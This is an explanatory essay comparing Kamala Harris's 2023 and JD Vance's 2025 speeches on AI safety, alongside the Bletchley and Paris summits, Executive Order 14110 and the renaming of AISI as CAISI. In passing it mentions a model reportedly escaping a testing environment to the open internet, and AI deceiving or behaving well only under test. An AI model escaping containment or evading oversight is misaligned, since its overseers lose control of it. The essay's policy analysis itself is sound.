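# Kamala Harris and JD Vance on AI Safety: How the US Vice Presidents' Message Changed from 2023 to 2025

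## Background: two vice presidents and two AI summits

In a speech in London on 1 November 2023, Kamala Harris, US Vice President under Joe Biden, called on governments to address the "full spectrum" of risk from artificial intelligence (AI), including both threats to humanity and harms to individuals. On 11 February 2025, three weeks into Donald Trump's second term, her successor JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Each had travelled to Europe for an international meeting on AI, and the meetings also differed considerably.

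### What "AI safety" means

People use "AI safety" in a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, it means preventing AI systems from harming anyone in any way. In the narrow sense, it concerns the worst outcomes that could follow from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Harris argued for the wide sense. When a politician dismisses "safety", it is not always clear which sense they mean.

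Present harms are those people already suffer. For example, an employer's screening software rejects women because most of the past hires in its data were men. A fraudster clones a grandchild's voice and calls the grandmother to ask for money. A teenager makes a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording) that puts a classmate's face on a naked body.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage, through misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that an AI system makes it feasible for someone to do great harm deliberately, such as by using a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways that people cannot stop or correct. This can happen without anyone intending harm, so the remedies differ. A company can make misuse harder by screening requests, checking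 who its customers are and guarding its models against theft. Those measures do little to prevent loss of control. For that, developers need ways to train a model to reliably do what they intended, to notice when it does not, and to shut it down.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear, and specialists have not settled how much belongs under "safety" either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It counts both voice-cloning scams and biological weapons as malicious use, though only the weapons could be catastrophic, and it groups loss of control with ordinary unreliability under malfunctions. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2026 edition leaves to other bodies.

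The evidence for catastrophic AI risks has grown since both speeches, and most of the following findings were not available to either vice president. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reported that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. It also treated models' growing capacity to undermine human oversight as an early warning of loss of control.

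### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak's British government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries.

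On the first day, the governments agreed on a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It addresses everyday harms first, noting that AI was already in use in housing, employment, health and justice, and calling the issues of fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content "critically important". It then describes substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" of frontier AI, with most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It says the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

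Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed this declaration. It contains promises to cooperate, to build scientific understanding and to meet again, but no enforceable duties. It also contains a sentence in favour of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, so the argument for light regulation was already present in the founding document of the safety summits. The meeting still had some practical results, including the mandate for the series of reports that Bengio chairs.

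Harris gave her speech in London, outside the summit, and represented the United States at Bletchley the next day. In *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, Harris (2023) said that part of the American role required "some understanding and appreciation for the full spectrum of risks". The hosts had built the event around frontier models, and she was pressing them to give more weight to other risks, so catastrophe was not her only concern.

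### Paris, February 2025

After a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. President Emmanuel Macron dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS, "action" meant adoption, and the themes were innovation, investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, and France announced over €109 billion of investment. Researchers discussed loss of control over AI, but mostly at side events.

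The final statement reflects these priorities. Its signatories list six aims, including wider access to AI, sustainability, better conditions for innovation and international cooperation on governance (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They want AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and they commend the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. On trust and safety, the only specific risk they promise to keep addressing is the risk to information integrity. The text does not address weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the statement, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

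The Canadian copy carries 60 signatures, from 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* has 64, perhaps because others joined late. All three sources agree that China signed, as it had at Bletchley, and that the United States and the United Kingdom did not. RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, in his speech at the Paris summit, offered to cooperate with foreign governments on security and share advances in AI.

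The United States' reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration are less certain than many accounts suggest. The Law Gazette, an English legal magazine, reported that the US government declined to give reasons. CSIS cites unofficial reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Some journalists inferred the reasons from Vance's speech. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), for example, explains the refusal by citing his warnings about excessive regulation and ideological bias.

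The unofficial reasons fit the text better. The statement mentions gender equality, linguistic diversity, sustainability and several United Nations processes, all of which the new administration had cause to dislike. It is harder to read as excessive regulation, since it regulates nothing, and one of its aims, avoiding market concentration, is close to a worry that Vance himself had voiced. Neither explanation for the US refusal is that the statement took catastrophic risk too seriously, and it contained almost nothing on that subject.

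Britain refused to sign because, a government spokesperson said, the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Asked whether Britain was following Washington, the prime minister's spokesperson said they did not know the American reasons, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, presents the refusal as a possible defence of what Bletchley had begun. If one country could decline to sign because the text was too weak on security, a missing signature is weak evidence of a government's view of AI safety. Within days, Britain also moved away from the word "safety", renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

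### How Harris and Vance came to the subject

Harris came to AI from consumer protection and law enforcement. On 4 May 2023 she and senior officials met the chief executives of four companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden also dropped in. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023) lists the three main topics as openness about AI systems, ways to test their safety, and their security against attackers. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) said the companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products. She linked the subject to her earlier work as attorney general of California, when she pursued online scammers and set up a privacy unit, and as a senator, when she took part in the investigation of Russian interference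 in the 2016 election.

In July 2023 Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, including the heads of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, and AARP, which represents older people. *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (Harris, 2023) reports that they described elderly people whom scammers had targeted with AI, women who lost job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers were monitoring them. Harris rejected what she called the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public. Her later insistence on addressing the full spectrum of AI risks makes sense given these examples, which were all present harms to people whom a summit on frontier models was likely to overlook.

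Axios' *J.D. Vance's short career in venture capital* (2024) reports that Vance spent six years as an investor at three firms: Mithril Capital, the firm of the investor Peter Thiel; Revolution, the firm of the AOL co-founder Steve Case; and Narya, which Vance co-founded and which raised money from Thiel, Marc Andreessen and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Some of his deals at Revolution involved AI, according to Quartz's *J.D. Vance, Donald Trump's pick to be vice president*. Despite these ties to the technology industry, as a senator for Ohio he favoured breaking up Google and praised Lina Khan, then the government's leading antitrust enforcer.

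Vance made his fullest early remarks on AI rules at a Senate hearing on privacy on 11 July 2024, four days before Trump chose him as running mate. They appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). Vance began by admitting to several worries about AI, including that more believable chatbots would help predators reach children. He called that concern legitimate, but feared that people were using it to justify premature rules that would entrench the large companies already in the lead and keep out newcomers who might create the next wave of jobs. He found it suspicious that the chief executives of these large companies so often came to Congress to describe "terrible safety dangers" and ask for quick regulation. The witness he was questioning, Morgan Reed of a trade association for app developers, agreed that companies with large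 compliance departments tend to behave this way.

Vance's argument is incomplete as an argument about safety, because a company can profit from a rule against a real danger. His remarks are more about who gains from regulation than how large the danger is. His position also suits venture capitalists, who make money when small firms overtake big ones. By the summer of 2024, it was close to a standard Republican position on the committee. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, opened the same hearing by complaining that Biden's AI policy protected "giant incumbent operators", and Eric Schmitt of Missouri followed with much the same argument.

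### What a vice president's speech is evidence of

The US Constitution gives the vice president a tie-breaking vote in the Senate and first place in the line of succession, but no authority over AI policy. A vice president cannot issue an executive order or direct the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing institute. Any influence the office has comes through the president. When the White House announced Harris's trip, it described her London address as a speech on the administration's vision for AI, and at Bletchley she credited Biden with the executive order on AI he had issued three days earlier. Vance was likewise speaking for his administration. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) notes that his speech closely followed an order Trump had signed on 23 January.

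Such a speech is therefore good evidence of what an administration wanted foreign governments and companies to hear. It is much weaker evidence of what the speaker privately believes. It can also mislead readers about what officials at home are doing, since a government may stop using a word while continuing the work it describes, or keep using the word after the work has stopped.

The comparison is also difficult because the president, the governing party, the host's agenda and the state of the technology all changed between London and Paris, along with the speaker. With only one speech on each side, nobody can work out how much each change contributed. If Harris had gone to Paris as president or vice president, she would have faced an audience that had come to hear about investment, and she would probably have said more about opportunity than she did in London. I would not guess how much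 more. The French agenda clearly explains some of the difference between the two speeches, but Vance's Senate remarks suggest that it doesn't explain all of it, because he held his view about incumbents before he became vice president.

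## The speeches in London and Paris

Harris spoke for about fifteen minutes to around 250 guests at the US embassy in London, according to the pool reporter Nadia Bilbassy-Charters (2023) in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. Vance's speech at the Grand Palais in Paris was about as long. People mostly remember each speech for a phrase or two, but the full transcripts are more complicated than those phrases suggest.

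### Harris in London

In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, better harvests and help against climate change. She then warned of cyberattacks on a larger scale than any seen before and of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said that people often call these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger the existence of humanity, and that they demand global action. This passage is three sentences long, and she did not return to either danger.

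She added that other threats were already causing harm and that to many people these "also feel existential". She asked whether it was not existential when a faulty algorithm removes an older man from his health plan, when an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, or when a young father is wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also called it existential for democracy when a flood of AI-enabled misinformation leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction.

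Harris used "existential" in two senses. In the literal sense, a danger is existential if humanity might not survive it. A weapon that killed millions would be a catastrophe but would not meet that standard. In her second sense, a harm is existential if it can ruin one person's life. She argued that governments have a duty to act on both kinds of harm, without claiming that they are equally large. On that basis, she defined AI safety as addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", which includes threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

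The White House had planned this as a reply to people with a narrower agenda. In a background note reproduced by Bilbassy-Charters, an unnamed official acknowledged that many people wanted governments and companies to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. The official said Harris would use her time in Britain to argue that present harms also needed action, and added that she often asked "existential to whom?" when speaking about AI.

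Harris wanted government to have a large role. She welcomed AI companies' voluntary commitments but called them only a first step, arguing that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, public safety and democracy. She called for legislation "that strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation" and pointed out that existing consumer and privacy laws already applied to AI companies. She said that she and Biden rejected "the false choice that suggests we can either protect the public or advance innovation".

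That last claim is easier to accept in general than in particular cases. Some rules place little burden on innovators. Others, such as a requirement to finish safety tests before releasing a model, could delay useful products, and a government has to decide how much delay is worthwhile. Harris gave no example of such a conflict and did not say how to settle one.

She also announced a new institute to test AI models, 30 countries' support for American principles on military AI, and a $200 million pledge from ten foundations. Politico reported that she had pressed White House staff since June for a timetable so that she could present a finished executive order. Her aides said she wanted other countries, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint. The Politico article appears in *FLASHBACK* (2024), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns on technology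 policy.

Harris mentions neither loss of control nor China in the speech. Both of her catastrophic examples involve people misusing AI. ITPro Today's *World leaders are gathering* quotes Sunak, her host, warning a few days earlier of an extreme, though unlikely, case in which "humanity could lose control of AI completely". According to the background note, AI should not serve the interests of "authoritarian governments", but Harris did not use that phrase in the speech, perhaps because China was a guest at Bletchley that day.

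### Vance in Paris

Less than a minute into *Remarks*, Vance (2025) set aside AI safety, which he described as the title of an earlier conference, in favour of AI opportunity. The New York Times report *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I.* (2025) says he went out of his way to separate himself from Harris's speech, but the transcript does not mention Harris. Vance distanced himself from the Bletchley summit and its title, then made four points.

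Vance's first point was that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard". He said the administration would ensure that the most powerful systems were built in the United States with American chips, and that it wanted other countries as partners.

Vance's second point was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His main examples were EU laws. He complained that the Digital Services Act made American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation", and that the cost of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, led some small firms to block European users. At home, he said, the action plan that Trump had ordered in January would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". His best-known line was that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He went on to say that it would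 be won by building, by which he meant power plants and chip factories.

Vance also repeated an argument about incumbents that he had made in the Senate and would make again in 2026. He said that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already lead the market, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Taken literally, a good rule could pass this test, but Vance did not name one that had. He also applied the test selectively. He said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, yet the companies that the Times lists as facing European fines and investigations include Apple, Google and Meta, which are among the largest incumbents in the world. He did not mention the Digital Markets Act, one of the European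 laws behind this enforcement, which is meant to stop such companies from locking in their users and to help their competitors.

His third point concerned bias and censorship. He recalled that AI image generators had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, and he promised American AI would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' speech. He agreed that the internet should be safe but said stopping a predator from reaching a child is very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion "that the government thinks is misinformation".

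Vance also warned that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He told other governments that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", and he mentioned cheap, subsidised CCTV and 5G equipment. He never named China, although the Times called one of his warnings "a not-very-veiled reference" to it. He promised to stop adversaries from "attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". This was the closest he came to discussing catastrophic risk, and his remedy was to deny adversaries the technology.

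The fourth point was a "pro-worker growth path". Vance said AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". He said AI industry leaders who talked about replacing workers had missed the point. Later he made the more modest claim that almost all of the most immediate uses of AI supplement workers rather than replace them. That could be true in 2025 even if AI went on to cause large job losses, which "never" rules out. He promised training, better preparation in schools and "a seat at the table" for workers in major federal decisions.

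Vance's only explicit concession on AI safety came about half a minute before the end of his speech. He described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution, and said that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. He argued that if countries held themselves back on things "that could be conceived of as dangerous", such as AI, they would put the project of the American founders at risk. He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters", without saying which concerns should remain.

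### Differences and common ground

| | Harris, London, 2023 | Vance, Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, faulty or biased algorithms, deepfakes, disinformation | Excessive regulation, ideological bias, censorship, theft and hostile use of AI by authoritarian regimes |
| Who is harmed | Humanity, individuals, communities, democratic institutions, vulnerable groups | Start-ups and small firms, people whose speech governments restrict, countries that rely on authoritarian suppliers |
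| Role of government | Test models, require developers to share safety results, pass new laws | Keep rules light, treat large and small firms equally, protect AI and chips from theft, train workers |
| Role of companies | Honour voluntary commitments as a minimum, then follow binding rules | Innovate freely; large companies that ask for safety rules deserve suspicion |
| Workers | Workers' rights appear once, as an aim of the foundations' pledge | AI will raise productivity and wages and "never replace human beings" |
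| Foreign rivals | None named | "Authoritarian regimes"; China not named |
| International rules | Apply existing rules to AI and write new ones with allies, the G7 and the United Nations | Only rules that foster AI; objects to European regulation of American companies |

The two disagreed most sharply about misinformation. Harris feared that AI-generated falsehoods would damage democracy, while Vance feared that governments would restrict people's speech in the name of fighting falsehoods. This dispute is important but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

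Harris and Vance agreed more about large technology companies, which neither trusted. Harris expected companies to neglect safety if governments left them alone, while Vance expected them to use safety rules against their competitors. The same company could do both, so a government that took both warnings seriously would want binding rules that small firms could afford to follow, which neither vice president proposed in these speeches.

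Harris and Vance also both assumed that other countries should learn from the United States. Harris said American policies should "serve as a model for global policy", and Vance invited governments to follow the American model if it made sense for them. Vance said far more than Harris about jobs, which is surprising because she had met union leaders to discuss AI less than four months before her speech.

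Neither speaker discussed loss of control. In both speeches, the gravest dangers come from people who use AI as a weapon. Vance's sword comparison fits this view, since a sword does nothing until somebody picks it up. But the two differed on catastrophic risk. Harris called it profound, said it demanded global action, and announced that developers would have to give the government their safety test results. Vance offered only to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, and said nothing about American criminals misusing models released by American companies.

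### Did Harris dilute the idea of safety?

Politico called Harris's emphasis on present harms a "gentle rebuke" to a summit with a "laser focus" on existential risks that had not yet materialised. *Nations pledge to work together to contain ‘catastrophic’ risks of artificial intelligence* (Chan and Lawless, 2023), an Associated Press report, contrasted her call for legislation with Sunak's warning against rushing to regulate. Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, replied that people exaggerated the distinction between short-term and long-term risks. He said companies were already training models in some cases 50 times more powerful than existing ones, so the risks from those models were also near-term. This is a fair objection to any argument that treats catastrophe as a distant problem. Harris did not quite treat it that way, but she described only the other, non-catastrophic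 threats as "currently causing harm".

Some of the friction was about national prestige. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the Americans had "cut across the summit", and called the timing of their announcements insensitive. A British official answered that Washington had told London about its planned institute months earlier. Sunak told Harris that her speech was "incredibly significant".

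The harshest criticism of the content of Harris's speech came from *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) in The Spectator Australia. The article objected that people lost health cover by mistake, went to prison wrongly and spread disinformation before AI existed. It argued that Harris had fallen back on the civil rights language she was comfortable with, when the issue might be that a badly programmed technology "might kill all of us".

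The first objection is weak because biological weapons and cyberattacks also existed before AI. The question is whether AI makes each harm more common, larger or harder to correct. A faulty algorithm can repeat its mistake in every case it handles, while an official who makes a mistake affects one case at a time. The second objection is stronger because a badly programmed system that unintentionally kills people is an example of loss of control, which Harris left out.

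The article also predicted that AI would divide people politically, with Elon Musk and the "tech-y right" worried about extinction and Harris's side worried about bias. Fifteen months later, Vance, a Republican vice president, told a summit to stop hand-wringing about safety, so the prediction did not describe the American right very well.

Harris's supporters thought she had broadened an agenda that was too narrow. The Tech Oversight Project led a coalition of safety, labour and competition groups that thanked her for highlighting harms people were already suffering, and its director, Sacha Haworth, later called her "a champion for AI safety". Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, published when she became the likely Democratic nominee in 2024, concluded that she took catastrophic risks seriously and also wanted a broader definition. It based this on the passage about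 weapons and her statement that voluntary commitments were not enough.

A later study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), found that people remained aware of present threats even when confronted with apocalyptic warnings. This weakens one argument for Harris's approach, that the Bletchley agenda needed correcting because talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. But summits have limited time and governments have limited budgets, so one subject can still displace another there. The study also leaves open whether a focus on present harms distracts people from catastrophic risks.

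Another argument is that ordinary people respond to harms they can picture. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation. This supports Harris's choice to talk about individual people, although jobs might have been a more effective example than facial recognition. However, evidence about persuasion doesn't show which risks are largest.

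Judging by the text alone, the charge of dilution is partly right. Harris gave catastrophic risk three sentences in a fifteen-minute speech, and an audience could have thought it was the less urgent half of the subject. But she did not deny or belittle the risk, and some of the measures she announced, particularly model testing, applied directly to it.

### Did Vance dismiss safety?

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, published *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* on the day of Vance's speech. It praises the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology until its developers can show that it is safe. R Street prefers "permissionless innovation", in which developers may try things without prior approval. It argues that heavy regulation would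 weaken Western companies and let autocracies such as China fill the gap, harming free speech and privacy as well as business. It also describes Biden's approach as "fundamentally fear-based". That description does not fit Harris's London speech, in which she opened and closed with the benefits of AI and denied that protection and innovation conflict.

Others welcomed the speech for different reasons. The Free Press' *Politician Gives Good Speech* praised its warning about overregulation. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, was "thrilled" by the focus on opportunity and argued that AI is not inherently unsafe, so people should talk about responsible use rather than safety. Ng's distinction works well for a tool that does what its user wants, but less well for loss of control, which responsible use may not prevent.

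Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* praised the summit for largely ignoring what it considered far-fetched risks, and complained that the Seoul summit had focused almost exclusively on safety. Harris's supporters had made a similar complaint about Bletchley. The article also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who disagreed with its view: "You cannot have innovation without safety." Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made a similar argument when she spoke directly after Vance, who had already left the room. AI "needs the confidence of the people, and has to be safe", she said. Harris had rejected the "false choice" on much the same grounds.

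Von der Leyen also gave Vance some of what he wanted. According to the Times, she said, "We have to cut red tape and we will". Adamson and Madhani (2025) covered the speech for the Associated Press in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*. The headline on Fortune's copy of their article seems to credit Vance with those words. Macron had called for simpler European rules the day before, so Vance was pushing in a direction that some European leaders already favoured.

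Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, attacked the speech at length in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He made two factual objections. He said Vance was wrong about incumbents, because OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had consistently opposed the relevant regulations, in public and in private. He also said AI was already replacing some people, such as translators, so Vance's "never" was an article of faith.

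The objection about jobs refutes Vance's stronger claim, but not his remark that most immediate uses of AI supplement workers. The dispute about incumbents is harder to settle. As Vance complained in the Senate, chief executives had told Congress that AI was dangerous and needed rules. But a company can ask for regulation in general and still oppose each specific bill. If that is what happened, Vance and Mowshowitz were both right, because Vance was describing what the companies said and Mowshowitz was describing what they did. It would also mean that large companies did not expect to profit from the rules being proposed, which would weaken Vance's reason for suspecting those rules.

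Mowshowitz also wrote that Vance opposed taking "any precautions whatsoever", which overstates Vance's position. Mowshowitz quoted the passage about Lafayette but stopped just before Vance said that safety concerns still counted. Much of Vance's wording supports a milder reading, that he objected to premature rules. He criticized "excessive" regulation, an "overly precautionary" regime and restricting AI "now". This matches what he had told the Senate the previous July.

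Vance never said what would make an AI rule timely, so his Paris speech is consistent with thinking such rules premature or thinking them unnecessary. He described no danger that would justify regulating AI developers, no evidence that would change his mind, and no safety measure he supported apart from keeping the technology away from adversaries.

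## Official acts: the executive orders and the safety institute

Harris's promise that AI developers would give the government their safety test results was based on Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed two days before her speech. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has eight guiding principles, which include civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and support for workers as well as safety. It therefore covers much the same risks that Harris described, but its main demands on AI developers concern catastrophic risk.

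### How Executive Order 14110 treated catastrophic risk

The order applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. For example, a model could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities across many targets. It could also permit the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", a loss-of-control risk that Harris did not mention in her speech.

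Biden told the Commerce Department to make these companies report their training plans and how they protected the training from attackers. The companies also had to report who held each model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

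Companies had to inform the government but did not need its approval to release a model. Before NIST finished its guidance, a company that had run no red-team tests had no results to report.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Using it meant that Biden did not have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law, but also that the next president could end the duty by signing an order.

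Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to perform 10^26. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also required companies to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, but in practice it would take longer because clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum.

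A computing threshold is useful because a company can estimate how much computing it will use before it trains a model, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the threshold is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same ability with less computing, and a very large model may be harmless. The order partly allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly.

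### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of Biden's orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and called for an action plan. It also required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

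The reporting duties for models and computing clusters lapsed. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a president could impose similar duties again. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) also survived, because the Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST and its testing agreements with companies were voluntary. The government could still ask to see a new model, but it no longer required companies to report their test results.

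Later acts fairly closely followed Vance's Paris speech, which had promised light regulation and AI free from ideological bias. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 action plan that called for removing onerous regulations, and an order the same month to keep ideologically biased models out of the federal government.

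### From AISI to CAISI

Harris had announced AISI on the day of her London speech. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), it would evaluate and mitigate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination, watermarks for AI-generated content, and privacy.

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier companies. AISI and its British counterpart also jointly tested models before release, according to NIST's news list.

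On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

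| | AISI, as announced in November 2023 | CAISI, as announced in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Evaluate and mitigate dangerous capabilities and other AI risks | Be industry's main contact in government for testing; evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Dangers named | "Dangerous capabilities", harmful algorithmic discrimination | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI |
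| Rules and standards | Write guidance that regulators could use, including on watermarks and privacy | Help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Work abroad | Share information and research with similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology; assess foreign AI |

Lutnick's complaint does not describe AISI very well. The institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone, although its guidance might have helped agencies that had such power. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School the day after the announcement, found the language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised to uphold national security standards while saying that standards would not limit innovators.

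The new mission was also more specific about weapons than the old one. Lutnick's department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", two of which Harris had named in London. The word "demonstrable" favours risks that a tester can show directly, for example by asking a model to break into a computer. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate because a model might behave well during a test and badly afterwards. The list does not rule out work on loss of control, but it gives officials less reason to pursue it.

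### What the institute did next

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, asked CAISI to work with American developers on evaluating national security risks from frontier models, and to help with research on making AI systems easier to understand and control. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The plan asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quoted that last instruction in a letter to Lutnick.

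By March 2026, NIST (2026) was listing five focus areas for CAISI. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, and a third was tracking competition with China. The other two were supporting secure deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities could fit under secure deployment, but the institute no longer described its work that way.

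Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the institute who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI. The institute had also made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, although the Commerce Department removed the details from its website in May 2026 without explanation.

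Most of the public evaluations have been of Chinese models. NIST's list includes several from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. According to Khanna, the model escaped a testing environment the following month and reached the open internet. The escape is a small example of the kind of behaviour behind worries about loss of control, and anyone could download the model's weights.

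CAISI had less success in Washington. Trump's officials removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume, and Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

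### The government returns to reviewing models

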